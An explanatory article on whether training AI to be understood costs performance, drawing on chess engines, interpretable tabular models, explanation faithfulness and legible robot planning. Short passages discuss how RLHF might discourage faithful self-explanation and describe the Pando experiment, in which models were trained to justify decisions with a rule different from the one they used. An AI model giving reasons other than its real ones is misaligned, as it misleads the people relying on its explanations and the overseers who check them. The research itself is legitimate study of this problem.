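# Training AI to win and training AI to explain

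## Training for results and training to be understood

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programs acquire their abilities from data or practice instead of rules written by a programmer. Most training aims at results, such as winning a game, giving a correct answer or getting a robot arm to reach a cup. Developers can also train a program so that people can follow what it does, check it or learn from it. Researchers in chess, robot planning, debate, language models and mathematics have studied whether training a program to be understood worsens its results, and by how much.

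Chess makes the gap easy to see. On 23 January 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played White against the former champion Viswanathan Anand at the Tata Steel tournament in the Netherlands. By move 70 each player had a king and a knight, with three pawns for Carlsen and two for Anand. Carlsen advanced a pawn to a5, attacking Anand's pawn on b6. Instead of capturing it, Anand pushed his own pawn past it to b5. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes the game with analysis by a chess engine, a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring positions. For Anand's move, the analysis consists of the label "blunder", the figures 0.94 and 2.94, a note that the capture was best, and a line of fourteen single moves that starts with the capture.

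The figures are White's advantage, measured in pawns, before and after Anand's choice. They show that the push worsened Black's position by the equivalent of two pawns, but not why. The printed line is little help, because White's king takes a Black pawn almost at once, and the recommended capture looks no better than the push. The reader also can't tell what Black should do if White leaves the line, or whether the push would still be wrong with the knights on other squares. A strong player could supply a reason that the engine's output doesn't include: once the b-pawn has gone past, no Black pawn can stop White's pawn on a5 from reaching the end of the board and becoming a queen. That pawn was the only one Carlsen had left when Anand resigned six moves later.

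Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, start with another Carlsen–Anand game from 2019, in which Anand played d4 but the engine Stockfish ranked c4 first. They complain that engine evaluations in general identify the preferred move but leave out the chess ideas behind it. Anand seems to agree. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, quote an interview in which he said that people can still disagree with engines, "but we have lost the ability to explain why".

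### Results as the objective

A training objective is the number that a training procedure is designed to increase. The program being trained is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the network, computes the objective, and adjusts the parameters slightly to increase it.

In reinforcement learning the network acts, a reward follows, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the result. In chess it might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so that an elegant win earns exactly as much as an ugly one. Write $x$ for the task, $y$ for what a system with parameters $\theta$ does, and $R$ for the reward. The objective is then

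$$J_{\text{result}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)],$$

the average reward over the tasks and over the system's own random choices.

The standard example is DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which, according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), mastered chess through self-play without human supervision. In self-play, the current network plays both sides. At each turn, a search guided by the network's first guesses looks ahead from the position and usually reaches a better judgement than those guesses. After the game, training moves the network's first guess towards the move the search chose, and its forecast of the outcome towards the actual result. The improved network then plays the next batch of games. The training uses no games between people and nothing people have written about chess.

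AlphaZero is a chess engine, and engines mainly differ in how they search and how they score. The score, or engine evaluation, is a single number, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An engine scores the position at the end of each line, then works back to the current position by assuming that each side picks its best move at every turn. The resulting sequence of best moves is the principal variation, which Lichess printed for Anand. Lichess also converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a winning chance with the formula $1/(1+e^{-0.00368c})$. By that formula, the push to b5 raised White's chances from about 59% to about 75%. Stockfish 18, the strongest engine when Press and Golubev wrote, evaluates millions of positions per second, so a score and a principal variation show only a tiny part of its calculation.

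Playing strength has its own number, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating rises after better results than it predicted and falls after worse ones. Only differences between ratings in the same pool of players carry meaning. Against an opponent rated $R_B$, a player rated $R_A$ should average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Carlsen had 2835 that day and Anand 2773, which gives Carlsen an expected 0.59.

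Unlike engines, language models produce prose. They are the neural networks behind chatbots, trained to continue text one short piece at a time. Many of them write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer a question. Each new piece of text depends on everything already written, so the steps can help the model reach its answer. Here too, developers often use an outcome reward. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and does not score the steps.

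Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" and contrast them with language models, which write fluently about chess but play it much less well. They estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, two general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced. The median grandmaster is rated about 2730 in fast games on Lichess. If the ratings are comparable, the weaker model would score about two points in a hundred games against that grandmaster. Playing at this level also limits its value as a commentator because, as Bhaskar and colleagues observe, the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move it explains.

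### A listener's performance as the objective

Training to be understood needs one more participant. The listener is the person or weaker model who receives the explanation and whose performance can test it. Give the listener $L$ a task $t$. Let $S_L(t \mid y)$ be the listener's score after seeing the system's output $y$, and $S_L(t)$ the score without it. Then the objective is

$$J_{\text{listener}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[S_L(t \mid y) - S_L(t)].$$

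Subtracting the unaided score expresses the result as a gain, but it does not change which system comes out best, because the unaided score does not depend on $\theta$.

Success at being understood can't be measured until someone specifies the listener and the task. A page of chess engine lines may be very useful to a grandmaster but useless to a beginner. The task could be to predict the system's next move, play on from the current position, spot an error, or solve a similar problem a week later without help. The idea of judging a program by what people can do with its output goes back at least to 1988, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a criterion of this kind, but it is easy to leave the listener and task vague.

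In an experiment by Cui and colleagues, the type of written plan that helped chess players most depended on who was reading it. The players were 30 university students and OpenAI's language model o3. They played puzzles with and without a plan, and an engine converted each final position into a winning chance between 0 and 1. Some plans came from a chess manual, and o3 had written the others from an engine's analysis. The students averaged 0.437 without a plan, 0.531 with the manual's and 0.513 with o3's. As a player, o3 averaged 0.387 without a plan, 0.588 with the manual's and 0.619 with the model-written ones.

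The students' preference for the manual was small compared with the spread between students, and it also depended on the test. Those scores come from puzzles in which the opponent had up to three replies at each turn and the game continued with the one the player handled worst. When the opponent played the engine's top reply instead, the students did better with the model's text, scoring 0.604 against 0.573 with the manual. It would be hard to say which text was more understandable in general, and Cui and colleagues present their method only as a measure of how well a description works for a given class of players.

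A developer can also train for both aims at once, for instance on the sum $J_{\text{result}} + \lambda J_{\text{listener}}$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the listener counts. If a larger $\lambda$ yields a system with a lower $J_{\text{result}}$, the two aims conflict. This may not happen, because when two moves are equally good and one is easier to follow, the system can choose that one without getting a worse result.

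### What "explaining" can mean

People explain things to each other for different reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several: to improve one's own understanding, to check whether the explainer has got it right, to teach, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. The reasons given in work on machines are partly different, and some don't involve words.

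- An explicable plan is a plan close to the one an observer expected.
- Goal-legible motion is movement from which an observer can quickly infer the goal (roboticists simply call it "legible").
- A strong player can leave positions that a weaker partner is able to handle.
- Putting expertise into words gives the listener something to use on the spot, like the written plans for the chess puzzles.
- Teaching succeeds when the listener does better later, with no explanation at hand.
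- A checkable solution is one whose correctness a weaker verifier can judge without being fooled by wrong solutions.
- Persuasion succeeds when a judge accepts the claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- Readable reasoning is reasoning text that a person can read and follow, whether or not it shows what caused the answer.

"Comprehensible" is the general word for behaviour or text that a given listener can follow. Success in one of these senses doesn't guarantee success in the others. An eloquent argument for a wrong answer can persuade a listener but does little to help them check the answer, and a robot that always does what its owner expects may never teach the owner anything.

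### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most of these senses leave open whether an explanation reflects what went on inside the system. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning that produced the decision.

In the example of Anand's pawn, suppose someone asks a language model why the engine ranked the capture first, and the model answers that the push leaves White a pawn on a5 that no Black pawn can stop. The answer is plausible and true of the board, and a student could use it. But the engine ranked the moves by comparing the scores of a great many positions, and the answer contains no evidence that this pawn affected those scores. A full record of the search, with every parameter of the scoring function, would be faithful, but nobody could read it.

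Truth about the task is therefore separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point with a definition by the researcher Camburu, under which a sound argument for an answer is still unfaithful if the model reached that answer another way. Press and Golubev accept this limit for their own chess explanations, which they test on new positions but do not present as a copy of the engine's internal reasoning. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" differently. They apply it to a description from which a player can recover the engine's moves, whether or not it reflects how the engine chose them.

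A chess student may need only an explanation that is true of the board, but a court needs to know how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied on the defendant's address, the judge has no way to notice, and a more convincing explanation leaves the defendant worse off.

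Language models may be especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, could discourage the model from explaining its own answers faithfully. The listener here is a rater, whose only task is to approve answers. The suggestion is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because a rater can tell whether a text is convincing but usually can't see what produced it.

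Testing for faithfulness is harder than asking people what they think of a text. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites one early approach, the ERASER benchmark, which tests whether extracted passages suffice for a model's decision by having the model predict from those passages alone. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different tests may measure different aspects of faithfulness.

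McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, warn that if a network's internal representations bear no resemblance to human concepts, there will be limits to how well people can understand even a perfectly faithful explanation of its decisions. AlphaZero learned without human games to imitate, so its training did not guarantee such a resemblance.

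## Why reward for results alone does not produce comprehensible behaviour

AlphaZero's developers rewarded it for winning, not for choosing moves that people could follow. A general argument suggests that systems trained in this way will usually be hard to follow, and that changing this may cost some performance. It concerns policies, which are rules that fix what a system does in each situation, and it has four premises:

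1. An outcome reward gives the same score to a comprehensible and an incomprehensible route to the same result.
2. Many different policies perform about equally well.
3. Few of these policies resemble what people do.
4. Restricting the choice to comprehensible policies can never raise the best attainable score.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that training for results alone will rarely produce comprehensible behaviour. Premise 4 is about how much must be given up to get comprehensible behaviour, and it allows that the answer may be nothing.

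### Many ways to earn the same reward

Premise 1 follows from the definition of an outcome reward, which gives every win the same value, however elegant or ugly. If an obscure policy wins 90.1% of its games and a clear one wins 90%, the objective even ranks the obscure policy higher, no matter how much easier the clear one is to follow. In practice, such a small difference may not affect training, in which case the starting point and chance determine which policy it produces.

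*CAMEO* (2022) illustrates premise 2 with a textbook problem in which a program must walk past the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. Two common learning methods find different routes: Q-learning stays close to the edge, while SARSA takes a longer and safer path. If the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, both routes earn the same as long as the program never slips. A hiker would probably choose the safer route, but this reward does not favour it.

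Identical behaviour can also come from different inner workings. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert policy, each from different random starting parameters. They used a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks still differed in which input variables influenced them most. An explanation faithful to one network could therefore misdescribe another that makes all the same choices.

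Premise 3 is the least secure, because it depends on where training starts. AlphaZero started without human games, whereas a language model starts from a vast amount of human writing and may keep habits that people recognise. Resembling people is also different from being comprehensible. A rule that sorts loan applicants with six yes-or-no questions may look nothing like a loan officer's judgement, but anyone can follow it. The argument holds only if comprehensible policies are a small share of the good ones, so that training seldom reaches one by accident. This assumption is plausible for chess, but it isn't based on a measurement.

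### Three policies

Suppose a developer can choose between three chess policies. Each plays the same opponents while a group of listeners tries to predict its moves. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Games won | Moves predicted by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 80% |
| C | 75% | 95% |

Moving from A to B doubles the share of moves that listeners predict without reducing wins. But an outcome reward gives both policies 0.90, so training only for wins does not favour B, and a developer may well end up with A. Moving from B to C raises predictability by 15 points but lowers wins by 15 points. This is a true trade-off, because no available policy has both B's wins and C's predictability.

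The combined objective $J_{\text{result}} + \lambda J_{\text{listener}}$ separates the two cases. If $J_{\text{listener}}$ is the share of moves that listeners predict, the policies score

$$A: 0.90 + 0.40\lambda, \qquad B: 0.90 + 0.80\lambda, \qquad C: 0.75 + 0.95\lambda.$$

Any positive $\lambda$ puts B above A. C overtakes B only when $0.15\lambda > 0.15$, which means $\lambda$ is greater than 1 and the developer values a point of predictability more than a point of wins. With a smaller positive weight, the developer gets B without giving up any wins.

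A researcher who compared only A and C would find that gaining 55 points of predictability meant losing 15 points of wins. The researcher would have to test systems between the two to discover that the first 40 points could be gained without losing any wins.

### Whether the best comprehensible model is also the best overall

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all available policies and $C$ the subset that a given listener can follow. Then

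$$\max_{\pi \in C} J_{\text{result}}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\text{result}}(\pi),$$

because the best policy in $C$ also belongs to $\Pi$. This proves premise 4, but it does not give the size of the gap. If the developer in the example requires listeners to predict at least 80% of moves, B qualifies and the gap is zero. If the requirement is 90%, only C qualifies and the gap is 15 points.

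Most of the dispute about this gap concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Researchers call a model interpretable if people can follow its whole calculation, and a black box if they can't. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He gave decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine many trees, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

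Critics later used another idea from the same essay against this conclusion. Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The best-known of these critics is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

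In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) define the Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best one. They argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models, using a geometric argument from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022). They treat each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate balls of radius $\delta$. Each ball contains a simple model, so a set that fits $k$ balls contains at least $k$ simple models.

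Noise in the data helps make the set large. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records. A very flexible model tends to fit this noise as if it were a pattern, so it predicts new cases little better than a simpler model does.

Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. The organisers asked for explanations of black-box models because they thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. An interpretable additive model predicted 73.8% of outcomes correctly, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees (many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. The results varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the three models effectively tied. A single decision tree with seven end points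 also reached about 72%.

This is consistent with the assumption that comprehensible policies are rare. Even if only one good model in a million is simple, the developer can search for it without losing accuracy, but training that ignores simplicity is unlikely to find it.

The argument does not carry over easily to chess. Rudin and colleagues limit their case mainly to tabular data with noisy outcomes. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, separates statistical causes of the Rashomon effect, such as noise and small samples, from structural ones, such as variables that nobody recorded. More data can distinguish models that seem equally good only because the sample is small. A chess program can generate as many games as its developers can afford, and the rules of chess involve no chance. Results from noisy loan data are therefore little reason to expect a simple rule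 to match Stockfish.

### How large the gap is in practice

Several comparisons have found little or no gap in accuracy between interpretable models and black boxes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalized additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. A generalized additive model draws one curve per input variable and adds up the values, so a reader can inspect each one. After 68,500 runs, the paper concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate than decision trees and decision lists by only a limited margin.

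Black-box models have improved since then. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that gives prediction methods Elo ratings by treating each of 51 datasets as a game between them. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the ratings as of late October 2026, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1000. The best version of the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model, had 1254. XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, had 1359, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, had 1957. By the Elo formula, the additive model should beat XGBoost on about 35% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2%.

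An Elo rating reflects only how often a method wins, but the benchmark also measures by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 20.6% lower than the additive model's, 17.8% lower than XGBoost's and 4.4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. The additive model is therefore close to XGBoost and well behind the newest systems. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten are now all either tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on a huge number of tables) or systems that automatically select and combine models. The leader's advantage over XGBoost grew from 123 Elo points in *TabArena*'s original results to 598 in October 2026, so a model that tied with the best black boxes of 2024 may not match today's.

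Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a smaller but clear gap on 13 real datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Four black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model scored 0.900 and a simple linear model 0.883, so the additive model recovered half of the black boxes' advantage over the linear one. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. An additive model cannot represent these because it sums a separate curve for each variable.

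Where errors have serious consequences, developers can use an interpretable model for most cases and a black box for the rest. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes such hybrids, which become more accurate and less interpretable as they pass more cases to the black box. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies decisions about kidneys from deceased donors. Its system used interpretable rules to decide 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost.

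Most of these studies classify models as interpretable because of their form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges relying on structural stand-ins, such as the size of a tree, because interpretability partly depends on human judgement. But a short decision tree doesn't help a reader who doesn't understand the variables in it. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) asked people how well they understood the variables in two datasets, one about phone customers and one about smokers. It then compared models using the five most useful variables with models using the five that people understood best among the ten most useful. Using the better-understood variables lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 0.2 in the other. Only 54 people supplied usable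 ratings, and the researchers have yet to test whether the resulting explanations are easier to understand.

Even when an interpretable model is equally accurate, it may take more work to build. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that specialists must build their knowledge of the subject into the model. It also quotes physicists working on the Large Hadron Collider who expect a trade-off between performance and interpretability whenever neural networks are involved.

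The evidence shows that interpretable models can sometimes match the accuracy of black boxes, but not that they generally do. The accuracy gap can vanish on noisy data with few important interactions, but it is often substantial when interpretable models are compared with the strongest current black boxes.

### When a restriction improves what training finds

Premise 4 compares the best policies that exist, but developers have to use the policy their training finds. In the chess example, unrestricted training might get stuck at a policy that wins 85% of its games, while training that also rewards predictability finds B and wins 90%. The inequality would still hold, since B was available to both procedures, but the restriction would have improved the result.

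This could happen because a smaller set of policies is easier to search, or because a simple model can fit less noise. Stating reasons might also help directly, as when a language model's intermediate steps help it reach the right answer.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) tested the effect of selecting for simplicity, using medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find if-then rules, with conditions such as "age above 50", that reproduced the network's answers. The algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined sets of rules and kept the better ones. One version selected only for agreement with the network, while another also selected for fewer conditions.

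Selecting for brevity cut the average number of conditions from about 100 to 6 across the nine combinations of dataset and training split. The extra conditions had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on familiar kinds of patients, which averaged 84.4% with them and 84.7% without them. Accuracy rose in four combinations, fell by at most 0.8 points in four, and stayed the same in one.

The neural network was still slightly better on familiar patients, averaging 86.4%. On patients with unusually high or low measurements, the short rules averaged 82.6% and the network 77.5%. So which model is better depends on the patients it will be used on. But the network was small, and the researchers used the number of conditions as a proxy for explainability instead of testing readers.

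### A separate explainer

Developers could also avoid the restriction by letting one system perform and another explain. Policy A would keep winning 90% of its games while a second program told listeners what A was doing. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a separate explanatory model as one way to support human understanding when people no longer need to check AI's results. The explainer can be a model trained to translate solutions for a weaker reader, or a fixed procedure such as SHAP or LIME, two popular methods that estimate how much each input variable contributed to a particular prediction.

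This arrangement avoids the drawback in premise 4, because the developer can still choose the best performer. It may be enough for a listener who wants to learn about the subject rather than the machine, as a chess student does.

The main reply is that a simplified account may mislead, because it usually leaves out part of a complex calculation and the listener can't tell which part. Selbæk and Hammer measured how much is missing by rebuilding a model's predictions from the explanation alone. They drew a curve of each variable's estimated contributions, added up the curves and compared the totals with the model's real outputs. On their scale, 1 means perfect reproduction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average output. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54, although LIME rose to 0.76 when they allowed the curves to be rescaled.

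A curve of a model's average output against one variable does not show interactions between variables. Suppose a bank's model flags a payment when either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not when both are. If each is foreign half the time, independently of the other, the model flags payments with foreign cards as often as payments with domestic ones, and the same is true of addresses. Both curves are flat, so a reader would conclude that neither variable matters, although together they determine every decision.

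The same experiments weaken the practical case for this kind of explainer. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895, almost the same as the 0.900 of the additive model that Selbæk and Hammer trained directly. A user who wants to understand predictions through separate curves could therefore use the additive model. Its predictions come entirely from its curves, but its AUC is 0.017 lower than that of the black boxes. A user who needs the higher AUC has to accept that the SHAP curves are incomplete.

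An explanation can also give the wrong reasons for a decision. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule and, in some versions, to justify them with a different one. For example, a model might decide based on a system's logging setting but cite the user's access to tools. The mismatch was deliberate, so the experiment does not show how often it arises in ordinary training. It does show that a model's accuracy is not evidence that the reasons it gives are the ones it used.

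Rudin therefore recommends interpretable models over black boxes explained after the fact for high-stakes decisions. The case for this is weaker when people can test an explanation themselves. A chess student can play out the position to see whether the reason holds, but someone refused a loan usually can't rerun the bank's model with one figure changed.

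## Plans that match what people expect or show what the machine intends

A developer who wants people to understand a robot can change what the robot does or explain its behaviour without changing it. Researchers have compared the two options in automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Every action uses resources such as time or energy, so the program can calculate, before the robot moves, how much more it would use by acting in a way that is easier to understand.

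A planning model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including each action's preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects and cost. The cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, written $C(\pi, M)$, is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan fails in $M$. $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan that works in $M$.

When a person is watching a robot, two models matter: the robot's own model, $M_R$, and the model that the observer attributes to it, $M_H$. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, illustrate the difference with a robot that has to darken a bright room. If the robot can't easily move around, breaking the light bulbs may be its easiest plan. A person who doesn't know that the robot has trouble moving expects it to adjust the blinds or switch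 off the lights.

### Acting as the observer expects

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, define an explicable plan by two conditions:

$$\pi \text{ reaches the goal in } M_R \quad\text{and}\quad C(\pi, M_H) \approx C^*_{M_H}.$$

An explicable plan is one that the robot can carry out and that costs about as little as the best plan in the observer's model. The definition doesn't limit the plan's cost to the robot. Its excess cost, $C(\pi, M_R) - C^*_{M_R}$, is zero if the robot's lowest-cost plan already looks sensible to the observer, but can be very large if the observer doesn't know about an obstacle. If the observer expects something impossible, there may be no explicable plan.

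Zhang and colleagues built a planner that learns what observers find sensible. People label each action in a set of example plans with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if there seems to be none. A statistical model learns to predict these labels, and the planner then favours plans with few predicted blanks. A related version favours plans whose next task is easy to predict. In simulations with a small rover, on problems where an ordinary planner's choices were hard to follow, this version needed 24.6 steps on average, 6.5% more than the ordinary planner's 23.1.

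The researchers then tested the method on a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, but people couldn't tell them from the light ones. In one problem, the plan that took the robot the least effort was to leave a heavy block in place and stack two light ones on top of it. This plan looked wasteful because it took more actions than moving the heavy block.

Thirteen people watched videos of the most efficient plan and the explicable plan for each of eight problems. They found a purpose for 77.8% of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97.3% in the explicable ones. They rated the most efficient plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable ones 9.65. The researchers had picked problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use. The participants only watched, so the ratings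 don't show whether explicable plans help people working beside the robot.

### Movement that reveals the goal

The people in the block experiment knew what the robot was trying to do. If a robot arm reaches towards two cups that stand close together, an observer may have to work out which cup it will take. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that this calls for a different kind of movement. Predictable motion is likely given the goal, while goal-legible motion makes the goal likely given the motion so far. (Researchers also call written solutions legible when they are easy to check, which is a separate property.)

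Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both. Let $\xi$ be a path from the start $S$ to a goal, and let $C[\xi]$ be its cost as the observer sees it, for example its length. People tend to expect efficient movement, so the predictability score falls as the cost rises:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}.$$

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. For legibility, suppose the observer has watched the arm move from $S$ to a point $Q$. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to goal $G$, and $P(G)$ the probability of that goal before the arm moved. Then

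$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G).$$

The fraction compares the best trip to $G$ that begins with the observed movement with the best trip from the start. If the movement would be a wasteful way to reach $G$, then $G$ becomes less probable. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts for a time $T$:

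$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t.$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the beginning, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

Suppose two cups stand 2 decimetres apart, 10 decimetres in front of the hand, and the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. Cost is path length in decimetres, and both cups are equally likely at first. The straight path is 10.05 long. Halfway along it, the hand has made almost as much progress towards the left cup as towards the right one, so the formula gives the right cup a probability of only 55%. If the hand instead swings out to a point 5 decimetres forward and 2 decimetres to the right of the centre line before turning in towards the cup, the probability at that point is 68%. The whole path is then 10.48 long, about 4% more.

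The bend adds 0.43 to the best trip to the right cup. It would add 1.17 for a robot that wanted the left cup, so the observer can judge the left cup less likely long before the hand arrives. The straight path is the shortest, so any path that leaves it to make the goal clearer must be longer. An explicable plan is less efficient than the robot's best plan only when the observer's model differs from the robot's. Goal-legible motion can be less efficient even when both agree on how efficient each movement is, because the observer doesn't know the goal.

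A motion can be both predictable and legible, such as a straight reach for the only cup on a table. Dragan and Srinivasa also show three goals in a row, where the straight path is the most legible way to the middle one because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal.

The researchers tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. Some participants knew the goal, imagined the movement and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched what they had imagined. On average, they rated the direct movements 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated ones. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and correct answers earned more points the earlier they came. These participants averaged 6.75 points with the exaggerated movements and 5.73 with the direct ones, compared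 with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of movement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in both the ratings and the scores.

Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point, which the legibility formula doesn't account for. With two goals, the score keeps rising as the path swings further out, however long the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, people recognised a moving dot's goal sooner as the cap rose from the minimum to 40, but raising it further didn't help. Another 90 people, who saw only the first half of a movement, were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320. At 320, more of them believed that the dot was heading for neither goal.

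A longer reaching motion can still improve the overall result. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that when people and a robot performed a task together, predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort. A person who can tell early which cup the robot will take can reach for the other one. In such tasks, the efficiency of one participant's actions is a poor measure of the team's performance, as it is when a chess player's weaker partner makes the next move.

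Researchers still use the 2013 definitions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) scores robot movements with the same formula, using path length to measure efficiency. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) use diffusion models, which are networks that turn random noise into a movement step by step. Both can make the motion more direct or more revealing of the robot's intent, as required.

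The formula for a whole path is less useful when a person and a robot share the controls, because the person may change direction at any moment. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) therefore scores single actions. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probability under the goal the robot has inferred and its probability under the goal most easily confused with it. A negative score means the action looks more like a step towards the other goal.

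### Correcting the observer's model

Instead of changing its plan, a robot can tell the observer what they have wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. The robot keeps its cheapest plan $\pi^*$ and looks for a set of corrections $E$ after which the plan is also the cheapest in the observer's model:

$$C(\pi^*, M_H + E) = C^*_{M_H + E}.$$

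Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person asks it to carry a block across a room and expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, so they see no reason for the tuck that Fetch adds before moving. The robot's model includes three facts that the person's model lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. Telling the person the first fact is enough to explain the plan.

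To find the shortest sufficient explanation, a program starts with the observer's model and tries corrections that agree with the robot's model. After each change, it finds the best plan in the corrected model, stopping when no plan is better than the robot's. The explanation is faithful in one respect, because the planner used the facts it cites. It shows why the plan is best given those facts, but not how the planner searched for it.

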